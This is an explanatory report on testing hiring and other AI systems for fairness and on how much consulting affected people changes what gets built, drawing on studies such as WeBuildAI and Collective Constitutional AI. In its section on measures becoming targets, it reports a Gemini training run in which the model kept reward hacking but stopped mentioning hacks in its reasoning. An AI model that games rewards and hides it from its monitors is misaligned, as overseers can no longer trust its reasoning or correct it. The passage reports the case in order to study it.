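Many employers do not have 2,000 applicants of each sex for one kind of job. They could instead account for the uncertainty by requiring the whole confidence interval, not just the measured ratio, to be above 0.80. With 200 applicants per group, the model with a true ratio of 0.70 would then pass less than 1% of the time, but a model that treated the groups identically would pass only about 30% of the time. A model with a true ratio of 0.90 would need to be tested on roughly 2,850 applicants per group to have an 80% chance of passing.

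The company could instead block a model only if the whole interval is below 0.80, but the model with a true ratio of 0.70 would then pass about nine times in ten. The choice of rule determines who suffers when there is little evidence. The strict rule requires the company to show that its model is acceptable, while the lenient one leaves others to show that it isn't. A small employer that applies the strict rule may find that it can't test the model well enough to use it.

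A cheaper option is to limit retries. The company might allow two attempts per release, record the failures, and send the model to a panel after the second one. The panel can ask what the team changed and why that should have helped, which is a good way to distinguish a repair from a retry that relies on chance. Two attempts still give the bad model a 39% chance of passing when the sample is 200 per group, so a limit works best alongside a bigger sample. Each attempt also needs new test data. If the team keeps using the same 400 people, it can adjust the model to fit those people in particular, and a pass is then weak evidence of how the model will perform on next year's applicants.

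### Why fairness measures conflict

Unlimited data would remove the luck but not the disagreement about what to measure. Suppose the company could somehow find out which applicants were qualified. It might then want its model to do equally well for two groups, A and B, on each of these:

- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of qualified applicants whom the model rejects.
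- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified applicants whom the model shortlists.

All three seem reasonable. But they are tied together by the base rate, written p, which is the share of the whole group that is qualified:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.3 in both groups, and each group has 400 applicants. Half of Group A is qualified. The model rejects 30% of those 200 people and shortlists the other 140. Because PPV is 0.8, these 140 make up 80% of the group's shortlist, so it contains 175 people, of whom 35 are unqualified. Group A has 200 unqualified applicants, so its false positive rate is 35/200, or 17.5%.

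In Group B, only 20% of applicants, or 80 people, are qualified, and the model shortlists 56 of them. The shortlist for Group B therefore has 70 people on it, including 14 of the group's 320 unqualified applicants, which is a false positive rate of 4.4%. An unqualified person from Group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one from Group B. The developers created this gap just by making the model equally good for both groups on the other two measures.

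This model would also fail the four-fifths test badly. It shortlists 43.75% of Group A and 17.5% of Group B, a ratio of 0.40.

The company could insist on equal false positive rates and raise Group B's to 17.5%. If the false negative rate stayed the same, the model would shortlist 56 unqualified people from Group B along with the 56 qualified ones. Half the Group B applicants recruiters met would then be unqualified, compared with a fifth from Group A, and some recruiters would probably start to distrust anyone from Group B. The ratio of shortlisting rates would still be only 0.64. The three measures can all be equal if the groups have the same base rate or if the model never shortlists an unqualified person, but few real systems meet either condition.

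*Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes the best-known dispute of this kind, which arose in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that helps courts decide whether defendants awaiting trial are too dangerous to release. The news organisation ProPublica pointed out that among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were more likely than white ones to receive a medium or high risk score. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both could be right, because the overall reoffending rate in the data was higher for black defendants. Whether COMPAS passed a quality gate would therefore have depended on the measure used, since it failed ProPublica's and met Northpointe's.

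Two fairness measures also gave conflicting results in the heart disease study. The original Cleveland model had a perfect equalised odds measure of 0.00, but its demographic parity difference was 0.31, meaning that the rates at which it flagged men and women differed by 31 percentage points. A gate that checked only error rates would have released it. If the error rates really were equal, that gap must have come from a difference at least as large in how often men and women had heart disease in the data.

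That makes it hard to see how the results reported for the corrected model can all come from one test on one set of patients. A model that was right about 86% of sick patients and 86% of healthy ones, for both sexes, would flag 86% of the sick and 14% of the healthy. With a gap of 31 points in actual disease, its flagging rates for men and women would differ by 0.72 × 31, or about 22 points. Hossain and colleagues report a difference of 4 points, with almost equal error rates and an overall accuracy of 86%. Even if the correction did work as reported, the gate cannot check whether flagging men and women at nearly the same rate is good for patients when one sex has the disease much more often.

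Somebody must therefore choose the measure, and the choice should depend on how each kind of error affects people. In hiring, equal false negative rates seem more important, since a wasted interview does less harm than a lost chance at a job. In court, the false positive rate matters much more, because a false positive can keep someone who would not have reoffended in jail.

Base rates need the same scrutiny, because they may come from the same skewed manager ratings that can make a biased model look accurate. Comparing shortlisting rates avoids this problem, because they do not depend on anyone's opinion of who is qualified. However, shortlisting rates may differ between groups for reasons that matter to the job, such as how many people in each group hold a required licence.

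### Using several measures and discussing the results

*Test-driven ethics* starts from this disagreement. *Test-Driven Ethics for Machine Learning*, an opinion article in a computing magazine, borrows the idea from test-driven development, in which programmers maintain a library of tests and run them as they improve the software. It recommends that developers treat every version of a system as a hypothesis about its ethical effects and look for where the hypothesis is wrong.

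The team starts by picking one principle and writing several tests for it. For a credit-scoring system, the article suggests that fairness might mean equal treatment of men and women, better conditions for the least fortunate, data obtained without deception, or a just use of the scores. Only the first is easy to calculate. Some of the others require observing how people use the system, and the article recommends ethnographic research, the study of people in their ordinary surroundings.

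Developers, managers, customers and people from marginalised groups then discuss the test results. These will often conflict, which is partly intended because it gives people something concrete to argue about. After release, the team records its decisions and looks for new requirements or changes in how people use the system. It takes up another principle in a later round.

With this procedure, participants would see all the results for the model with 400 applicants in each group together: equal PPV, equal FNR, unequal FPR and a shortlisting ratio of 0.40. They would have to say which of these they could defend to an applicant. An automated gate with a single measure would have passed or failed the model without anyone realising that there was a choice of measures.

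The article discusses the expense openly but reports no trial of the method. It also gives no rule for ending the discussion. The stated hope is for "a defensible compromise at each iteration", but the participants may not reach one before the launch date, and the method gives nobody the authority to block a release if they can't agree. A team could hold an excellent discussion and then ship the model unchanged. To work as a gate, the method would need a named person who decides, and a record of which measures that person set aside and why.

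### Choosing the test that gives the right answer

Having many measures also makes it easier to pick a flattering one. Meding and Hagendorff call this "fairness hacking", after p-hacking, which means trying different statistical analyses until one produces a significant result.

One of two ways a developer can change a fairness result is to keep the measure but compare different groups. In a simulation of this, 100 people had 1,000 randomly assigned characteristics, and the algorithm was equally accurate for everyone. Purely by chance, some characteristics appeared to reveal bias and others did not, so a person could support either conclusion by choosing which ones to report.

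The other version keeps the groups and changes the measure. Using survey data on Americans' medical care, Meding and Hagendorff trained a model to predict how much care people would use and compared the results by race on 12 measures. Four showed bias against white people and eight showed bias against black people. In another simulation, they made the algorithm far less accurate for one group, and three measures still showed no significant bias.

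A developer who keeps to one fairness measure can still choose among many ways to test a model. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) used equalised odds throughout and varied only the way they tested the model. They trained models to predict which Americans on low incomes had public health insurance, and compared the results by race. They treated each racial group separately or combined all the minorities into one, kept the smallest groups in the test data or dropped them, and tested on everyone or on part of the population, such as people in Los Angeles. These choices gave 28 ways to evaluate the same model.

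Scores on this measure run from 0, for no difference between groups, to 1. For 94.5% of more than 61,000 models, the same model's best and worst scores were at least 0.9 apart. Simson and colleagues looked closely at one model with a typical amount of variation. Its predictions stayed the same, but it scored 0.64 under their standard test and 0 under another.

Some of this spread probably comes from very small groups. When Simson and colleagues compared every racial group separately, they used the largest gap between any two groups as the score, and a group with only a few members can easily have an extreme rate. But dropping small groups or merging them with larger ones is not a solution, because it can hide bad treatment of the people in them.

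They also found that the cut-off strongly influenced fairness. This matters for the hiring company because recruiters may move the cut-off after the gate, for example by interviewing the top 10% of applicants in a busy month instead of the top 25%. They would then be using a different system from the one tested at the gate.

As a defence, Meding and Hagendorff recommend fixing the measure, the groups and the test data before anyone sees a result, and writing down the reasons. They also recommend confidence intervals and a correction for the number of comparisons. The simplest correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so 134 comparisons at an overall 5% leave less than 0.04% for each. In their medical data, a racial gap of 12.1 percentage points on one measure was statistically significant when tested alone but not after this correction. A company could abuse the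 correction by adding dozens of irrelevant comparisons, which would make a real gap much harder to establish, so the list of comparisons also needs approval in advance.

Simson and colleagues instead suggest running all the plausible tests and examining the whole spread of scores. A model would then pass the gate if it passed most reasonable tests, rather than a single one. This gate would be harder to game, though somebody would still have to decide which tests are reasonable.

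### When the measure becomes the target

Fixing the test in advance has a weakness, because everyone knows what they have to improve. If the screening model shortlists 60 men and 42 women, the team can raise the ratio from 0.70 to 0.80 by adding six women's names to the bottom of the list. If recruiters work down from the top and stop when their interview slots are full, they never reach those six women, so the model passes but the same people get interviews as before.

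Google has published an example of a measure improving while behaviour got worse, although it came from a training mistake and did not involve a release gate. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut that earns credit in training without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

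The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). During training, features of the model's solutions that go along with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words associated with reward hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. Anyone who used those words as the measure would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

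The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems. But the mechanism is simple enough to expect elsewhere. The penalty applied when the model mentioned a shortcut, so the model could avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. This made the reasoning less useful to developers as a guide to what the model was doing. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

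A company can apply the same precaution to its gates by keeping some measures out of development. The hiring team could train its model with the shortlisting ratio in mind, while somebody outside the team counted the women whom recruiters called for interview. The six names at the bottom of the list would not raise that count.

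## Whom do developers consult, and how much say do those people get?

At the hiring company, developers or their managers would probably choose the measure and limit for a quality gate, and applicants might choose differently. Stakeholder review is a way to find out what applicants would choose, but the term covers everything from a ten-minute survey to a veto.

### Ranking consultation by who decides

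The usual scale for comparing forms of consultation comes from American town planning. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) draws on federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods to rank participation on eight rungs. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials hold meetings to win people's support or correct their attitudes. On the next three, which Arnstein calls tokenism, people may hear about a plan (informing), comment on it (consultation) or sit on an advisory board (placation), but officials still decide. People gain real power only on the top three rungs. In a partnership they negotiate with officials, under delegated power they hold most of the seats, and under citizen control they run the programme.

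By these definitions, the forms of consultation that developers use would rank roughly as follows.

| Form | What people outside the team do | Who decides | Likely rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview or survey | Describe their needs or pick from a list of options | The company | Consultation |
| User test | Try a prototype and report problems | The company | Consultation |
| Expert panel | Examine plans and give advice | The company | Consultation, or placation if the panel has a permanent advisory role |
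| Workshop with affected people | Discuss trade-offs and propose designs | Usually the company | Consultation or placation |
| Shared decision | Negotiate, vote or veto | The company and the affected people, or the affected people alone | Partnership or above |

A method's name doesn't determine its rung. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) also placed methods on the ladder, and put both citizens' juries and impact assessments in the top band. In a citizens' jury, members of the public hear evidence and reach a conclusion, but if the company can ignore that conclusion, the jury has only given advice. At Microsoft, product teams write their own impact assessments and company reviewers approve them, so outsiders have no vote.

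Even participation on a low rung of Arnstein's ladder can be useful. In Denver, planners assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shops also gave them credit and cashed their wage cheques, so the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. But nothing obliged the planners to listen. Arnstein objects to consultation on its own because it gives people no assurance that anyone will take their views into account.

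People also need to know what they could ask for. Arnstein describes surveys in which poor mothers said they most wanted small playgrounds. Most didn't know their other options, and might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. The hiring company could make the same mistake by asking applicants which of two rejection emails they prefer, when many would rather have a person read their application.

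### What guidance expects and what companies do

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared the reasons published guidance gives for consulting people with the reasons developers give. They analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD, Amnesty International and the White House, but left out guidance written by companies. From these documents they identified five benefits that consultation is expected to bring. They then surveyed 130 people who develop AI systems, interviewed ten of them, and judged how far current practice could deliver each benefit.

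| Expected benefit | Organisations that mention it | Judged contribution of current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting decision power towards affected people | 26 | Very low |
| Understanding the setting in which people will use the system | 26 | Medium, for a limited set of people |
| Anticipating risks | 22 | Medium, for a limited set of people |
| Public understanding and trust | 16 | Very low |
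| Public scrutiny and monitoring | 15 | Low, for a limited set of people |

The survey asked each person mainly about one system they had worked on. The most common reasons for consulting anyone were to understand stakeholders' needs (58%) or concerns (52%), to make the system more usable (48%) and to meet customers' expectations (41%). Only 14% wanted to increase public trust, and 11% wanted to give the people affected a say. Legal requirements motivated 28%, who ranked them near the top of their reasons.

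Kallina and colleagues interpret these answers as showing mainly commercial motives. This isn't obvious from the survey alone, since a developer might want to understand people's needs for ethical reasons. The interviews make the interpretation more convincing. Nine of the ten interviewees described consultation as a way to meet the needs of users or customers, and several said the underlying aim was a product that would sell.

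Developers consulted typical users in 58% of cases, experts in the field in 23%, affected people who don't use the system in 11%, and the general public in 4%. The developers' own team often decided whom to involve (44%), as did senior executives and the legal team (35% each). An "ethics owner" had a say in only 14% of cases.

Some of these systems may not have affected outsiders at all. But the published percentages imply that 42 respondents expected their system to affect people who don't use it, and only 6 of those 42 reported involving such people. Of the 37 who expected an effect on the general public, 3 reported involving the public. Job applicants are in a similar position when a model screens them, because the recruiter is the user and the employer is the customer.

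Kallina and colleagues also conclude that developers were no more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it. The evidence for this is weak. Respondents reported involving the public in 3 of the 37 cases where they expected an effect and in 2 of the other 93. The difference was not statistically significant, but a real difference could easily go undetected with numbers this small. It is much clearer that most developers who expected their system to affect outsiders didn't consult them.

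Regulation seems to affect somewhat whom developers consult. In regulated industries, 59% of respondents reported involving their legal team, compared with 29% elsewhere, and 17% involved an outside risk assessor, compared with 2%. Similarly few respondents in both groups involved the public (3% and 5%). More respondents in regulated industries involved affected non-users (17% against 5%), but that difference was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

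Consultation also tended to come late. The most common methods were prototype tests (42%) and usability tests (41%), which require something to test. Eight of the ten interviewees said most outside involvement came in the later stages. None described setting the system's objective with its users or the people it would affect, and nearly all said that management, or a customer's management, had set it. For example, a job applicant consulted at this stage can complain about the video interface, but the company has already decided to score video interviews.

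The sample has several weaknesses. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The site had no filter for AI developers, so they selected people by related skills and screening questions. Of the respondents, 82% were men, 84% lived in Europe, and about a quarter had worked on AI systems for less than a year. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who cared about it, so the true rate of involvement in industry could be lower. But a programmer may not know whom the company's design researchers talked to, which would make the survey figures too low.

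### Why companies don't consult more widely

Lack of money and time hinders consultation, but interviews by Kallina and colleagues also suggest that some managers don't want to hear the answers. Eight of the ten interviewees said the results of consultation could conflict with their organisation's commercial interests. Seven said the results could conflict with what managers or colleagues personally believed the product should be. One interviewee felt pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". The same person had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management cared only about bad publicity.

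Groves and colleagues heard similar accounts when they interviewed nine people working at commercial AI companies and three outside specialists between September 2022 and January 2023. One interviewee recalled being ordered to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Others said that their companies gave nobody clear responsibility for public participation, that staff lacked the skills to work with community groups, and that this work earned little recognition. Companies also had little reason to publish what they learned, since publishing might damage their reputation or reveal something commercially valuable.

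These interviewees most often mentioned asking outsiders, generally experts, for feedback on a product. Many could list forms of public participation but had little direct experience of them. Groves and colleagues had mostly recruited people already interested in the subject, so they think the most likely explanation is that companies rarely use these methods, though they acknowledge that confidentiality could also explain it. The sample was small, despite 47 personal invitations, and everyone in it worked in Europe or North America.

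Consulting people about general-purpose AI would be difficult even with better funding. People can imagine how a hiring model might treat them, but they find it much harder to comment on a language model that other companies will build into thousands of products. One interviewee described a public discussion of AI models in general that lacked focus and, in the company's view, had no useful impact. Consultation may therefore work better when a company adapts a general model to a particular job, although by then it is too late to influence how the developer trained the model.

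### Projects that call themselves participatory

Research projects that advertise public participation ought to give people more say. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) examined 80 papers that reported using participatory methods to design AI systems, and interviewed 12 of the researchers and developers behind them. Their four-step scale, partly based on Arnstein's ladder, runs from consulting people, to including them in discussion, to collaborating with them on designs, to letting them own the process.

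Most of the 80 projects only consulted people. All of them let participants influence the user interface, but just 8 let them influence the model itself, such as its inputs, its objective or its cut-off scores. The number that involved people in shaping the system's scope and purpose was also 8. Fewer than a quarter of the projects met the same people more than once, and only 3 kept community members involved throughout. One interviewee admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". Project leaders chose most of the participants in 74 projects.

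None of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed let participants decide against using AI. But the researchers searched only for papers about designing AI systems. If participants had persuaded a team to drop the idea, the team might not have published such a paper. Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, list stakeholder feedback among the reasons organisations abandon AI systems, and note that evidence about systems nobody built is less likely to be published. Delgado and colleagues also searched mainly computing conferences, so they may have missed work by charities and policy institutes.

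In many projects, developers didn't speak to the people affected. Some used stand-ins, such as teachers playing children or actors playing patients. Others relied on design researchers to relay information between participants and engineers, and one interviewee on the engineering side "hardly got to talk to" the participants. A few trained a model on people's stated preferences and let it vote for them. In one such project, which allocated resources, participants first wanted resources near their own homes, then began to wonder whether poverty should count. A model trained on their first answers would have kept voting according to their original preferences.

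Developers can sometimes reasonably consult a stand-in, since a young child, for example, shouldn't have to sit through a long design workshop. But the hiring company would learn little about rejection by asking its own employees, because it hired all of them.

More recent research describes a similar pattern. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews about five years of studies and finds that users are still largely involved indirectly, often through design researchers, and typically after the team has settled the core features. Because it summarises earlier work, it can't show whether practice improved this year. *Voices in the Loop* (2026) describes a repository of participatory AI projects that records separately whether people were consulted and whether their input changed decisions. Such influence is hard to verify from public documents, which tend to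 give only a narrative account of it.

### Recording what happened to the advice

A company can make its consultations easier to check by recording them as they happen. In *FeedbackLogs*, Barker, Kallina and colleagues (2023) propose a document that a team adds to each time it consults someone. The log opens with the state of the data, model and measures before consultation, and ends with their state afterwards. In between, each record covers whom the team asked and why, what it showed them, what they answered, and every change the team considered in response. For each change, the team gives its reasons for accepting or rejecting it and reports the effect on the chosen measures.

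Here is an invented record for the hiring company, which plans to score recorded video interviews.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Starting point | The model scores speaking pace and pauses, among other things. The team has compared results for men and women but has no data on speech conditions. |
| Whom did we ask, and why? | Six people who stammer, contacted through a charity, because our tests could not show how the model treats them. |
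| What did we show them? | Their scores from a practice interview and a list of everything the model measures. |
| What did they tell us? | Pauses lowered their scores. They would like a written option but don't want to disclose a stammer to get it. Two asked why we score speech at all. |

| Change considered | Where and when | Decision and reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop scoring pace and pauses | Model inputs, before retraining | Accepted: we have no evidence that they predict good work | The six participants' average score rose from 41 to 55 out of 100 |
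| Offer everyone a written assessment | Application form, before release | Accepted: nobody has to disclose a condition | Unknown; check after three months |
| Stop scoring speech altogether | Purpose of the system | Rejected by the head of recruitment: we have a two-year contract for the video software | None |

**Summary:** We accepted two changes and rejected one. The product manager will report on the written option in three months.

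The rejected change may be the most useful line in the record. It shows later reviewers that the participants questioned the system's purpose and were overruled because of a software contract, so reviewers can raise the question again when the contract ends. If the line were left out, the company could truthfully announce that it had consulted people who stammer and acted on their advice.

A log can also show who is missing. Barker and colleagues collected partly completed logs from three people working on real projects. One log was for a chatbot to help patients manage their asthma, and both of its records describe consultations with clinicians rather than patients. The team may have spoken to patients at another time, but anyone reading the log would know to ask whether they had.

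The three practitioners whom Barker and colleagues interviewed expected logs to help with audits and to stop teams from losing track of why they had made a change. They also expected that chasing colleagues for entries would be a nuisance, and that searching many logs would be difficult in a large company. The interviews were a small test of whether the format is practical, and didn't measure whether teams that keep logs listen more to the people they consult.

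The company also writes its own log, and the template has no space for participants to correct what it says they told the team or to reply if their advice is rejected. The hiring company could send the six participants their record and add their comments, which would take little effort. This would still be consultation on Arnstein's ladder, but there would be better evidence of how the company had treated their advice.

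### Renewing an agreement

Curto and Comim (2023), in *SAF*, aim to give stakeholders more say. In their process, the Stakeholders' Agreement on Fairness, developers and affected people agree on what fairness means for a particular system. The process begins before development, when the team studies the setting, makes a first assessment of possible harms and identifies everyone the system would affect, paying special attention to vulnerable groups. Representatives of the affected people then agree with the team on fairness objectives. They may also conclude that nobody needs the system, in which case the company should not build it.

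If they decide to go ahead, stakeholders help define needs and join design sessions. The team looks for bias in the data and the model, tests prototypes with users, and publishes measures of whether the system meets the agreed objectives. After release it consults people again. The team repeats the process whenever it revises or retunes the model.

At the hiring company, this would give applicants a say in choices that developers made at the previous gates. Applicants and the company could decide together which errors matter most and set a limit on the difference between groups. When the company retrained the model, applicants could check whether the limit still made sense given the new results.

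Agreement alone doesn't make the result fair, and Curto and Comim set two minimum conditions. Groups should have equal selection rates, and a disadvantaged group should not make up most of the people rejected. In their example, black applicants should not be the majority of those a recruitment system rejects. The second condition would be a poor test on its own. If 100 of 1,000 applicants are black and the model rejects all of them, along with 800 of the other 900, black applicants are only 11% of those rejected. The equal-rates condition would catch this case. But if 80% of applicants are black, a company that picks names at random will probably still violate the second condition.

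The larger difficulty is enforcing the agreement. The development team identifies the stakeholders. The process doesn't explain what happens if they can't agree or if the company builds the system over their objections. Curto and Comim want participants to "feel empowered" to reject a system, but feeling empowered doesn't give them a veto. They acknowledge that nobody had tested the process in practice, and recommend starting with a pilot project whose stakeholders are easy to identify.

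Applicants are hard to identify in advance, and they have no organisation to speak for them. Most deal with an employer once and then look elsewhere. Arnstein warned that a few hand-picked representatives with no constituency are easy to outvote, and argued that people's influence depends on technical help and an organised community. A union, a disability charity or a job centre could nominate representatives and pay for an independent adviser. The company would also need to put the veto in writing and name the decisions it covers.

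Frequent retraining makes this harder, because a company that updates its model every week can't hold a new negotiation each time, and volunteers would soon stop coming. As with quality gates, the company could let routine updates proceed as long as the results stay within the agreed limits, and call people back for bigger changes, including any change to the limits.

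## Does consulting stakeholders change the system that is built?

A company can consult people and still build what it had already planned. To find out whether consultation changed a system, researchers need something to compare it with, ideally the system the same developers would have built without consulting anyone. Such comparisons are rare, and *The Right to AI* (2025) lists them as something researchers could do. The best evidence so far comes from a food charity in Pittsburgh and two language-model companies, Anthropic and OpenAI.

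### Sharing out donated food

412 Food Rescue, a charity, finds recipients for food that shops and canteens can't use in time, and volunteers deliver it to places such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers matched donations by hand, each handling more than 100 on a busy day. They tended to call the same places, so 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients. It would have to balance distance against need, because many donors are in wealthier areas and the neediest recipients may be a long drive away.

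Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, let the people involved set that balance. Over a year they worked with three of the charity's staff, eight recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers (counting one couple as a single volunteer). Each participant first made 40 to 50 choices between two invented recipients. One might be ten minutes away in a fairly comfortable area, and the other 40 minutes away in a poor one. From these choices, software estimated how much each person cared about up to eight factors and built a personal scoring rule:

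score = w₁ × travel time + w₂ × poverty rate + w₃ × weeks since last donation + …

Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand. Of the 15 who finished every session, ten preferred the rule the software had learned and five preferred their own.

Whenever a donation arrives, every participant's rule ranks all the eligible organisations, and the Borda voting method combines the rankings. With m organisations, each ranking gives m − 1 points to the first, m − 2 to the second, and so on down to zero. Participants also proposed how much each group should count, and the averages were 46% for staff, 24% for recipient organisations, 19% for volunteers and 11% for donors. With these weights, one employee's ranking counted about five times as much as one recipient organisation's. A dispatcher sees the top twelve organisations and makes the final choice.

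In *WeBuildAI*, Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had allocated in 2018. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 if one receives them all. The index was 68 for the dispatchers and 42 for the algorithm. The algorithm also allocated food to poorer areas, with a median poverty rate of 21.6% compared with 18.3% for the dispatchers, and shortened the median trip from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

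Not all of this improvement needed participants. Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so simply ending the dispatchers' habit of calling familiar organisations would have spread the food more evenly. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence that participation mattered, since neither the dispatchers nor the random method favoured them. But developers working alone could have written a rule that favoured poor areas, and Lee and colleagues didn't test one. The results also come from a simulation, which didn't allow for pantries refusing deliveries or volunteers turning down long drives.

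The exercise did make the charity's staff question some of their beliefs. They had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' rules varied, and some weighted recipients' needs as heavily as travel time. One employee began to wonder whether she had been listening mainly to the volunteers who complained.

### Letting the public write a model's principles

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a list of principles, the "constitution", and the model learns to prefer responses that fit them. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had members of the public write the list instead.

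The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything that a constitution couldn't achieve, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. That left 275 statements. They kept those with the broadest support, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

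Huang and colleagues then trained two models, one with the public's constitution and one with the constitution Anthropic had written for Claude. Everything else, including the data, settings and random seed, was the same. This is a much better comparison than the one in Pittsburgh. A hiring company could copy it by training one screening model with its own choices and another with applicants' choices, then comparing the shortlists.

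About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and on meeting the needs of disabled people. On a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. The models scored almost identically on general knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. The raters also scored the models for harm, giving 0 to the public's model and 22 to the other, a barely significant difference. But the paper labels this score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better.

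The public's model was 2 to 3 percentage points worse at reflecting Americans' political opinions, and this held for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model more often declined to give an opinion. If so, the result is consistent with the participants' wish for an impartial chatbot, which wouldn't answer a political survey the way people do.

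The reason bias fell is less clear. The public's constitution differed from Anthropic's in style as well as authorship. The researchers had removed repetition from the public's version, while Anthropic's used the word "harmless" six times. More of the public's principles also described good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. Anthropic's staff might have got some of the same improvement by editing their own list. The study also compared only one model per constitution, so it can't show how much the scores would vary between training runs. It also didn't directly measure whether the models followed their constitutions. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow any particular principle.

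### Checking OpenAI's rules against public opinion

OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that describes how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries read prompts on which reasonable people might want different answers. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. They did not have to read the Spec. An AI model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and OpenAI compared the two sets of rankings.

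People agreed with the AI model's ranking about 80% of the time. This figure probably counts pairs of answers, in which case guessing would have achieved 50%. The ranking model had also earlier been trained on human preferences, which OpenAI acknowledges probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Its rankings may therefore have matched people's partly for reasons unrelated to the Spec. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

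Researchers and an AI system turned these disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The reviewers considered risks that a participant judging a single answer would probably not think about, such as whether a looser rule could help someone manipulate people on a large scale. This is a sensible precaution, but it left the company to decide which public views to act on. OpenAI also said that proposals to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy were less likely to succeed. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

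The survey led OpenAI to edit its Model Spec, but it is unclear whether it changed the models, because OpenAI did not compare a model trained on the edited Spec with one trained on the old version. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the forms of public feedback in which the company is still investing.

### What 250 clinicians changed

Microsoft's Copilot Health answers health questions using people's medical records and data from devices such as smart watches. Before releasing it to some American users in May 2026, Microsoft had over 250 licensed clinicians from more than two dozen countries, along with members of the public, assess its clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety. Microsoft lists this consultation under the heading "What we have accomplished at scale" on the website for its 2026 report.

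Microsoft describes several safeguards in Copilot Health. For example, it asks follow-up questions when a user may have left out something important, such as a recent long-haul flight when they report a sore calf. A clinician could easily have suggested this feature, but Microsoft attributes it to clinical best practice in general. The 250 clinicians may have improved the product a great deal, but readers can't tell because Microsoft's account doesn't include what they found or what the team changed in response.

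Reporting an effect wouldn't take much more space. Microsoft could have written (with invented figures here) that clinicians judged 9 of 100 answers about leg pain unsafe, that the team added a question about recent travel, and that a second group of clinicians then judged 2 of 100 unsafe. This wouldn't show whether patients were better off, but it would connect the advice to a change in the product.

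Microsoft comes closest to such a connection in its separate research with users. It limited the first release of Copilot Health to American adults because they matched the participants in that research. The research therefore affected who could use the product, though because of who the participants were rather than anything they said.

Judged by the four kinds of evidence set out at the start, the cases compare as follows.

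| Case | The practice took place | It changed a decision | It changed the system | It changed what happened to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food donations (Lee and colleagues) | Yes | Yes: how to balance distance and need | Yes, but with no comparison to an algorithm built without participants | Only in a simulation |
| Public constitution (Huang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes: which principles to use in training | Yes, compared with an otherwise identical model | Not measured |
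| Model Spec survey (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes: edits to the Spec | Not measured | Not measured |
| Clinicians and Copilot Health (Microsoft) | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

### How the views of a minority can disappear

Participants disagree with each other, and developers have to turn their views into one system. How developers combine those views can matter as much as whom they invite.

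Suppose ten people in Pittsburgh rank three pantries, one near the donor, one at a middling distance and one far away. Six people rank them near, middling, far. The other four rank them middling, far, near. If only first choices count, the near pantry wins by six to four. Under the Borda rule, which here gives two points for first place and one for second, the middling pantry wins with 14 points, against 12 for the near one and 4 for the far one. The minority changes the result because it ranks the majority's favourite last and the majority's second choice first.

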